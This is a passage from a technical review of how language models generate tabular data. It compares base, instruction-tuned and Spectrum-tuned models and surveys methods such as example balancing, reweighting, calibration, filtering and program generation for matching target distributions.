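| Accuracy, Spectrum Suite | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Loss, free-text tasks | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Accuracy, ordinary capability tasks | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

The counts in the first and last rows each add up to one less than the total, as they do in the paper. Two of the seven gains in accuracy were on predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what instruction tuning teaches. The capability tasks were standard tests of knowledge and reasoning with one correct answer, and the tuned models still used examples well on them. The harm from instruction tuning was therefore specific to tasks in which examples had to change what the model would otherwise predict.

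Instruction tuning often lowered accuracy only slightly. In a task based on the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1 to 40.4 percent after tuning, but its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. The probability it gave to the respondent's real answer fell from 22 to 1.7 percent on average (geometric mean). The tuned model was far too confident when it was wrong. This overconfidence matters a great deal for generated tables, because their frequencies depend on the probabilities of all the answers, not just the top one.

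The averages also pool every value of k, so if a tuned model scores worse, they don't show whether it starts from a worse prior, learns less from each example, or both. Telling these causes apart would require the loss at each k or a measurement like the propagation slope.

### The tasks closest to tables

Spectrum Suite includes coin flips, draws from normal and categorical distributions, the Titanic passenger table and several sets of synthetic records. Three of the held-out tasks resemble filling in the last field of a record. In one, the model predicts a compound's solubility from its name in four chemical notations. In another, it predicts which of three flights a simulated traveller will choose, given each flight's time, duration, stops and price. In the third, the "number game", it predicts whether a person will say that a number belongs with a few others.

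| Task | Model | Loss, base | Loss, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | Gemma | 8.37 | 12.9 |
| Solubility | Qwen | 8.47 | 11.8 |
| Solubility | Llama | 8.51 | 8.55 |
| Flight choice | Gemma | 1.32 | 4.06 |
| Flight choice | Qwen | 1.29 | 2.92 |
| Flight choice | Llama | 1.45 | 1.41 |
| Number game | Gemma | 0.705 | 1.80 |
| Number game | Qwen | 0.697 | 1.28 |
| Number game | Llama | 0.864 | 0.770 |

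Gemma's base version assigned the true solubility about 90 times the probability that its tuned version did. Llama barely changed with tuning on solubility and improved slightly on the other two tasks. It also had the smallest gap between base and tuned versions in the tests by Jang and colleagues. The harm from instruction tuning evidently varies with how the developer does it.

The base models were not especially good either. Giving each of the three flights an equal probability would produce a loss of 1.10, which is lower than any base model's loss. The base models chose the right flight 41 to 44 percent of the time, so they had learned something about the traveller, but they assigned too much probability to their choices.

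### Training a model to match distributions

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create strong priors that are hard to override, or may concentrate too heavily on tasks with one right answer. Their proposed remedy, Spectrum Tuning, trains a base model on tasks with many acceptable answers. It works as follows:

1. Choose a task and collect its description and a set of example outputs, with their inputs if it has any.
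2. Shuffle the examples and join them to the description in a single text. In a fifth of cases, leave out the description.
3. Have the model predict every output from the text before it, and calculate the loss on the outputs only. If there is no description, skip the first output, since the model has nothing to base it on.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss, then move on to another task. Go through the data only once.

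Training on the first output teaches the model to spread its probability over everything that fits the description. Training on later outputs teaches it to update on the examples already in context. Shuffling the examples removes any information from their order, which encourages the model to treat them as exchangeable. The loss is lowest when predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, so if 30 percent of the examples are welders, the model does best by giving welders a probability of 30 percent.

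The researchers trained on about 39,000 of these sequences and tested the models on tasks from other data sources. On multiple-choice tasks, the Spectrum-tuned models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Their accuracy did not differ significantly in ten comparisons, improved in three and fell in two. On free-text tasks, they matched the base models in 28 of 33 comparisons, did better in four and did worse in one. Spectrum Tuning therefore mostly preserved the base models' steerability and made their probabilities more accurate on multiple-choice tasks.

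Instruction tuning made a bigger difference to the variety of valid output. The researchers used 22 tasks whose answers a program could check, such as naming a car brand, a chemical element or a US state. They generated 100 answers for each task and counted the distinct valid ones. The table shows the averages over all tasks and model families.

| Prompt | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
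|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

Without examples, fewer than a fifth of the base models' answers were valid. The tuned models produced mostly valid answers but kept repeating a few of them. Some tasks, such as naming a day of the week, have very few possible answers, so no model could average close to 100. Even when each model used its best temperature, the Spectrum-tuned models had the highest count in eight of nine settings.

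The researchers also tested how well the models matched a target distribution on seven other datasets, mostly of survey answers and ratings. The prompts had a description but no examples. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target was 0.083 for the base models, 0.228 for the instruction-tuned ones and 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning. In one dataset, the prompt described an urn of coloured balls, such as one red, two blue, four orange and six yellow, and the model had to give the colour of a random ball. In that dataset, the divergence rose with instruction tuning from 0.071 to 0.185 for Gemma and from 0.059 to 0.198 for Qwen, but fell from 0.124 to 0.086 for Llama.

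Training on several outputs in a row mattered. When the researchers calculated the loss on the first output only, as in ordinary instruction tuning, the number of different valid answers with three examples fell from 42.1 to 33.0. They also applied Spectrum Tuning to models that were already instruction-tuned. These models reached the same average divergence of 0.069, and their free-text loss was 5 percent above that of the standard version, down from 30 percent before the extra training. A fairly short period of training restored the ability to follow examples, so instruction tuning had evidently not destroyed it.

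The main drawback of spectrum tuning is that the model is worse at following instructions. Spectrum-tuned Gemma scored 41 percent on a standard instruction-following test, about the same as the base model, while the instruction-tuned version scored 81 percent. A prompt that relies on a long schema and detailed rules might therefore work less well, even if the generated values followed the examples more closely.

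### Varying the strength of training

Released models differ in many ways besides how strongly their developers tuned them, but Dierking and colleagues varied the strength of tuning directly. They found that a model became harder to steer as training continued, though they steered with instructions rather than examples and studied cultural values rather than tables.

They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing values. One asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side of a value, then tested them on new questions in three ways:

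- **Default:** the model chooses an answer without being told which value to follow.
- **Steering:** the prompt describes one side and tells the model to answer accordingly.
- **Recognition:** the prompt describes one side and asks which answer expresses it.

A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instructions for both sides, and as recognised only if it matched both sides correctly. Before training, Llama was steerable on 88 percent of questions and recognised the answers on 76 percent. After three passes of supervised fine-tuning, it chose the trained side by default on nearly every question. It was then steerable on 0.9 percent of questions and recognised the answers on 11 percent.

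Reward training gave similar results. With unanimous preferences, Llama's default choices matched the trained side on 52 percent of questions at a β of 5, 90 percent at 50 and 92 percent at 1,000. When the researchers reversed the preference on a quarter of the training questions, the choices still matched the majority side on 93 percent at a β of 1,000. The reward model had learned to favour that side almost everywhere, and training then amplified the preference. When the training preferences were split 55 to 45, the match at the same β was 70 percent.

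The recognition test was meant to show whether the models had lost the ability to identify the requested answer or could identify it but refused to give it. Most steering failures came with recognition failures, so the researchers conclude that refusal explains only a small share of the failures. They then trained the final Llama models on recognition questions alone. Recognition rose to 94 percent and steerability to 95 percent, while the default stayed on the trained side for 90 percent of questions. A model can therefore have a strong default and still be easy to steer.

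The models may have failed the recognition tests even though they still knew what the values were. A model that picked the trained side's option out of habit, whatever the question, would fail both tests on every item. Free-text answers suggest that habit played a part. When told to argue for the opposite side in their own words, the final Llama models still leaned towards that side, scoring 5.12 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement, compared with 6.28 for the untrained model. Choosing one of 14 occupations is more like answering a multiple-choice question than writing an argument, so the larger loss on the recognition tests might be more relevant to categorical fields, but that is a guess.

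*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) also suggests that tuning leaves the underlying ability in place. When the prompt contradicted a remembered fact, the base and tuned models used largely the same attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens, but tuning had changed how much weight these heads gave to the prompt. The tuned models were less likely to accept a short contradicting statement but still accepted a coherent passage. A table row is also short and unexplained, so tuned models might discount it for similar reasons, though the paper tested facts, not frequencies.

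### Larger models and reasoning

The comparison by Sorensen and colleagues covers models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. They see no reason the findings would not extend to larger models, but they did not test this. Companies rarely release the base versions of their strongest models, so outside researchers can't easily repeat the comparison at that scale.

Tests that include only tuned models give mixed evidence. In sampling tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o's average TVD was 0.52 with a plain request, 0.50 with demonstrations in the prompt, and still 0.43 when it was told to reason step by step. This is partly because the model needs a random number to carry out a sampling procedure, and when asked for one between 1 and 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent of calls.

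However, Ma and colleagues found that 20 contradicting examples could override field names in most of the newer, larger models they tested, although the weight given to prior knowledge varied widely between commercial models. Their study recorded only each model's most likely answer. A model can switch its top answer after a few examples and still give the new answer too much probability, much as the larger models in *BayesBench* pushed their coin predictions towards 0 or 1.

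Models trained to reason at length before answering may make this difference larger. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) proposes comparing base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of the same model to test whether reasoning helps it find the right rule from fewer examples but makes its probabilities more extreme than the evidence justifies. If so, a reasoning model generating a table might correctly infer that most people in a town are craft workers, then make nearly everyone a craft worker.

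## Ways to make generated data follow the examples more closely

Generated records can miss the target distribution for several unrelated reasons. The prompt may omit a value, the prior may still strongly influence the output, instruction tuning may have concentrated the model's probability on one answer, and truncated sampling may exclude rare values. Users can change the examples, correct the output, weaken the prior or have other software do the sampling. Each remedy addresses only some of these causes.

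### Balancing and grouping the examples

If a table has a rare class, a random set of examples includes few or no records from that class. *EPIC* (Kim, Kim and Choo, 2024) puts equal numbers of records from each class in the prompt and groups them by class. A census prompt might give the field names, list two people who earn over $50,000 and two who earn less, then repeat the field names and list another four people in the same arrangement. The prompt ends with the field names alone, and the model continues the pattern.

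The arrangement sets the share of each class in the output, so the model only has to write plausible records for each class. It could also keep truncated sampling from excluding rare classes. With the settings used in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, a model never writes "fraud" if its probability is below about 8.7 percent. A model that copied the frequencies of 80 examples, one of them fraudulent, would give fraud a probability of 1.25 percent, so it would never write "fraud". If half the examples were fraudulent, the probability would be well above the threshold, and the user could then mix the two classes in their real proportions.

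Kim and colleagues added records generated by GPT-3.5 to six real tables and trained classifiers on the result. On a table of travel customers, the classifiers' detection rate for the minority class rose from 57 to 78 percent, while their accuracy on the majority class fell from 85 to 78 percent. Judging from the scores, the test set held only about 25 minority cases, so each one changed the detection rate by 4 points.

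On that table, balancing raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 51 to 70 percent, and grouping added nothing. On the census table, grouping mainly improved efficiency. The average call returned 0.9 usable records without grouping, 8.6 with it, and 10.5 when the prompt showed the pattern twice.

### Choosing examples that fill the gaps

*TABGEN-ICL* addresses the weight of the prior. It treats the output as a mixture, as the pseudo-count model does:

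output = λ × prior + (1 − λ) × prompt distribution

Here λ is the weight of the prior. If λ is above 0, examples that match the target perfectly still produce output that leans towards the prior. Rearranging the formula gives the examples that would compensate:

prompt distribution = (target − λ × prior) / (1 − λ)

For the town in the first section, the prior was 60 percent professionals, 30 percent sales workers and 10 percent craft workers, and the target was 35, 30 and 35 percent. With a λ of 0.4, the examples should be about 18, 30 and 52 percent to reach that target. With a λ of 0.7, no mix of examples would reach it, because the prior alone would make 42 percent of the output professionals.

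The method does not estimate λ. It compares the records generated so far with the real table and looks for what is missing:

1. Put up to 500 random real records in the prompt, generate a batch and add it to a pool.
2. Pick a field at random and group the real records by its value, or by 50 ranges if it is numerical.
3. Add each group to the pool in turn and measure how far the combined records are from the real table. Alternate between two distance measures from one round to the next.
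4. Use the group that brings the pool closest to the real table as the next prompt's examples.
5. Add the new output to the pool and repeat from step 2 until there are enough records.

Each prompt after the first therefore shows records with something in common, such as the same occupation. This seems to make the model follow the examples more closely. When GPT-4o models generated Californian housing records from random examples, the locations mostly followed the models' prior knowledge. When the examples came from a narrow range of coordinates, the output matched them closely.

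The table compares this selection with random examples. All figures are errors in percent, averaged over five real tables, so lower is better. TabSyn is a generator trained separately on each of the five tables.

| Error | GPT-4o mini, random | GPT-4o mini, selected | GPT-4o, random | GPT-4o, selected | TabSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fields | 13.17 | 11.39 | 10.57 | 9.14 | 1.40 |
| Correlations | 19.57 | 17.07 | 13.46 | 12.86 | 2.36 |
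| Real variety missed | 8.08 | 4.67 | 4.25 | 2.80 | 2.29 |
| Unrealistic records | 6.63 | 5.54 | 4.00 | 4.93 | 3.76 |

The biggest gain was in variety, which the method targets. The error on single fields fell by only about 14 percent, and with GPT-4o it was still more than six times TabSyn's.

The method also needs a large real table to choose examples from. When the researchers cut one table to between 100 and 3,000 rows, selecting examples worked about as well as picking them at random, because the whole table could serve as examples. Both kinds of prompting did better than the trained generators in that test, and TabSyn failed to produce meaningful data.

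### Showing different examples in each call

Redrawing the examples for every call, as Kim and colleagues do, helps with fields that have too many values for one prompt. If a field has D equally common values, the average number of different values in n random draws is

D × [1 − (1 − 1/D)ⁿ]

For the 494 occupations in the card data, this gives:

| Calls | Occupations shown, 10 examples per call | Occupations shown, 80 examples per call |
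|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 10 | 91 | 396 |
| 100 | 429 | 494 |

A hundred prompts with 80 examples each can therefore cover a field even when a single prompt shows few of its values. But real occupations are not equally common, and one with a share of 0.01 percent would have a 45 percent chance of never appearing in the 8,000 examples.

Redrawing reduces the error from small samples but does not reduce the prior's influence. If the prior has a weight of 0.2 in every call, it still contributes 20 percent of the pooled output. If the prior and the table had no occupations in common, the pooled output's TVD from the target would be 0.2 however many calls the user made. Redrawing also sends thousands of real records to the model, which may rule it out for sensitive data unless the model runs locally.

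### Reweighting the output

A user who knows the target frequencies can correct the output afterwards. Each value v gets a weight:

w(v) = target(v) / output(v)

In the town, the output was 39 percent professionals, 27 percent sales workers and 34 percent craft workers, so the weights are 0.90, 1.11 and 1.03. The user can resample the records in proportion to these weights, or keep each record with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. The second method keeps 81 percent of the professionals, all the sales workers and 93 percent of the craft workers. The kept records match the target and make up 90 percent of the output.

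Rejection discards most of the records when a value is much rarer in the model's output than in the target. If a value makes up 2 percent of the target but 0.1 percent of the output, its weight is 20, and the user can keep at most 5 percent of the records. If the value never appears, reweighting cannot restore it. The target frequencies also need to come from a reliable source, such as official statistics, because reweighting to match 20 examples would copy their sampling error.

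Weights for one field do not correct the relations between fields. In principle, each complete record could have its own weight, but most combinations of values are too rare for their frequencies to be estimated. *SampleLLM* (Gao, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a predictive model to find which fields interact, counts combinations only within those groups, and treats the groups as independent. It multiplies the group frequencies by a classifier's probability for the label. A record's weight is the result for the real table divided by the result for the generated one.

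On a table of online ratings, this reweighting raised similarity to the real data from 93.3 to 94.8 percent. Gao and colleagues also sorted the real records into clusters and took one example from each. Without that step, similarity was 94.1 percent. Taking one record from every cluster gives small clusters too much weight in the prompt, so it makes sense to correct for this afterwards.

### Correcting the frequency of labels

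Reweighting a single field works best if the model gets that field's frequencies wrong but writes the right content for each value. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found evidence of this pattern in text classification with older models.

In one experiment, GPT-2 XL was given four labelled film reviews and rated others as positive or negative. A general preference for "positive" multiplies every review's odds of being labelled positive by the same factor, so it does not change their ranking. The model typically ranked a positive review above a negative one more than 95 percent of the time, whatever the mix or order of examples. Its average F1 score, which depends on the labels it chose, hardly reached 0.8. Good ranking is only indirect evidence about the content a model generates, since a model could rank real reviews well and still write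 unrealistic ones.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Write x for the review and y for its label, with p for the model's probabilities and q for the true ones:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

q(y | x) = q(x | y) q(y) / q(x)

If the model has the right content for each label, p(x | y) equals q(x | y). Dividing the second equation by the first removes that term, and p(x)/q(x) is the same for every label, so

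q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × q(y) / p(y)

The last factor is the weight from the previous section. To estimate p(y), Jiang and colleagues had the model generate 100 reviews from the same prompt, read its label probabilities for each review, and averaged the probabilities. They assumed the true labels were equally common.

Suppose the model labels 80 percent of its own reviews positive and gives a new review a 70 percent chance of being positive. The correction multiplies 0.7 by 0.5/0.8 and 0.3 by 0.5/0.2, giving 0.44 and 0.75. After rescaling, the chance of "positive" is 37 percent, so the answer changes to "negative". Across 12 models and 12 tasks, the correction raised macro F1 by up to 27 points.

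To use this correction on a table, the user would have to replace the assumption of equal frequencies, which would be badly wrong for fraud. The correction would also not fix errors in content. For example, Qwen-70B exaggerated the link between race and reoffending in *Compas*, and correcting the overall rate of reoffending would not remove that exaggeration.

### Discarding records with doubtful labels

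Seedat, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Curated LLM*, tackle wrong relations between the label and the other fields. Their method, CLLM, generates records from a small real table and then filters them. It trains a classifier on the real records and saves it at several stages of training. For each generated record, it takes the probability p that each saved version gives to the record's label, and calculates two averages:

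confidence = mean of p

uncertainty = mean of p(1 − p)

CLLM discards a generated record if a classifier's confidence in the record's label and its uncertainty are both low, meaning that the classifier consistently gave the label a low probability during training. Confidence is the average of this probability, p, and uncertainty is the average of p(1 − p). If p is always 0.05, the uncertainty is about 0.05 and the record may be discarded. If p is always 0.5, the uncertainty is 0.25, the maximum, and the record stays because the classifier rates the label as equally likely to be right or wrong.

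The table shows the AUC, in percent, of classifiers trained on different data and tested on real records.

| Table and number of real records | Real records only | GPT-4 output | GPT-4 output after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid, 20 | 68.5 | 73.8 | 73.9 |
| *Compas*, 20 | 63.1 | 68.0 | 67.9 |
| *Adult*, 20 | 77.5 | 50.4 | 71.5 |
| *Adult*, 200 | 82.1 | 41.0 | 75.8 |

The labels in the unfiltered *Adult* output were so poor that the classifier did no better than chance. Filtering improved the output considerably, but the real records alone were still better training data. On the other two tables, filtering changed little because the unfiltered output was already good. The share of records that the filter discards can also warn of poor data, since Seedat and colleagues found that it rose as the data's usefulness fell.

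CLLM's filter doesn't check how often each value appears, and it can distort those frequencies. If its classifier was trained on 20 people, none of them a high-earning cleaner, CLLM might discard every record of a high-earning cleaner, even if the model had generated the right number of them.

### Weakening the prior

Neutral field names make the model rely less on prior knowledge, as the beam experiments showed. Kim and colleagues replace the values of categorical fields with random strings such as "JY0" to help the model tell many similar true-or-false fields apart. On a medical table, this raised F1 from 82 to 92 percent when the examples were grouped. The random strings should also remove any prior about how common a value is, but they prevent the model from supplying valid categories that the prompt does not show.

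Removing field names and background information from the prompt is especially harmful when there are few examples. When Seedat and colleagues did this with 20 Covid records, precision, a measure of how realistic the output is, fell from 0.41 to 0.13.

Telling the model the target frequencies is easy but unreliable, and adding 20 matching examples barely helped in the GPT-4o tests by Jang and colleagues. *A Note on Statistically Accurate Tabular Data Generation Using Large Language Models* reports more promising results from asking the model for probability distributions. Software can then sample from them, although the probabilities may still reflect the model's prior. Spectrum Tuning improves the model's own sampling but requires further training.

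### Setting how far to trust the context

Following the examples more closely is a mistake if they are unrepresentative. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, propose that users state how often they expect the context to be right. They studied question answering, where a model receives retrieved facts that may contradict its prior knowledge.

Their argument concerns rules that ignore this expectation, such as always following the context. If the context is right with probability π, such a rule has an average score of

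S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

where S(1) and S(0) are its scores with right and wrong contexts. A rule that scores 70 and −60 averages 57 when π is 0.9 but only 5 when π is 0.5. A system that knows π can change its behaviour, so it can do at least as well as any fixed rule at every value. Greater trust in the context whenever it disagrees with the model does not help, because the size of a disagreement does not reveal which side is wrong.

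One system has the model list what it knows before answering, and a small trained network estimates how reliable each item is. A selector then compares the candidate answers and adjusts the odds of those from the context to match π, the fraction of contexts the user expects to be right. For example, if the odds were 1.5 to 1 assuming that half of contexts are right, a π of 0.9 would multiply them by 9. The system declines to answer if no candidate has a probability above one half.

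The system scored 45.3 with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, measured as percent correct minus percent wrong, compared with 29.4 for the best alternative. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 35.0 and 27.5. The system did not improve results where the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

Pham and Tran did not test table generation, which needs a spread of values instead of one right answer. For a single field, a user could apply the same idea by choosing a pseudo-count, the number of examples the model's prior is worth. A user who has 20 examples and trusts them as much as the prior would set it to 20, average the examples' distribution with the prior, and reweight the output to match that average.

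### Fine-tuning or writing a program

Fine-tuning with LoRA reproduced the 494 occupations far better than ten examples did, but it used far more data. With little data, prompting with examples can work better. On 20 Covid records, the fine-tuned GReaT method reached an AUC of 57 percent, or 66 percent after filtering, compared with 74 percent for CLLM with GPT-4. With 200 records per table, the filtered versions of the two methods had similar average ranks. GReaT fine-tunes a much older and smaller model than GPT-4, so these results are weak evidence about fine-tuning a current one.

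The model can also write a program that generates the records. Because the program draws values at random, it avoids the narrow output of instruction-tuned models and the loss of rare values to truncated sampling. *FASTGEN* (Nguyen, Schafft and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with having the model generate records directly, using the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the same field descriptions. The programs' output was closer to the real data on numerical fields in seven of eight tables and on categorical fields in eight of nine. The estimated cost of 100,000 records was about 10 cents with a program and $55 without one.

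Neither approach received complete example records, so the comparison does not show how well a program would perform against a good prompt with examples. Nguyen and colleagues also generate each field with a separate script, which loses the relations between fields. The scripts may also omit rare categories.

Programs that learn from the real table avoid much of this. In *Creation begins with understanding*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarise the relations between fields with decision trees and send Gemini 2.5 Pro the summary, without the records or field names. The model writes ten candidate programs, which run on the user's computer and take their frequencies from the real data. The user's software discards programs that are too slow or carry too much privacy risk, and keeps the most accurate of the rest.

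Over 12 tables, Li and colleagues' method had an average error of 3.8 percent for single fields and 3.9 percent for pairs of fields, compared with 3.7 and 4.9 percent for the best trained generators. However, they did not compare their method with prompting a model for records.

A program is also easier to correct than a prompt. For *Adult*, removing sex from the fields that determine occupation and adjusting the income probabilities cut the gap in high-income rates between men and women from 16.3 to 8.1 percentage points, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere.

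A simple method may be enough for the model to follow the examples closely. *From Data to Program* (2026) showed Claude Haiku 5.5 the first 50 rows of each table and asked for a program that would fit all of them. The model nearly always wrote a Gaussian mixture, a standard method that combines several bell curves, yet on average the output was closer to the real data than the output of a system built for the task.

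Such programs need enough real data to be fitted to. Seedat and colleagues had records of 20 Covid patients, with some younger age groups missing, and GPT-4 used its prior knowledge to generate plausible patients of those ages. A program that takes its frequencies from the same 20 records would have no basis for generating such patients.
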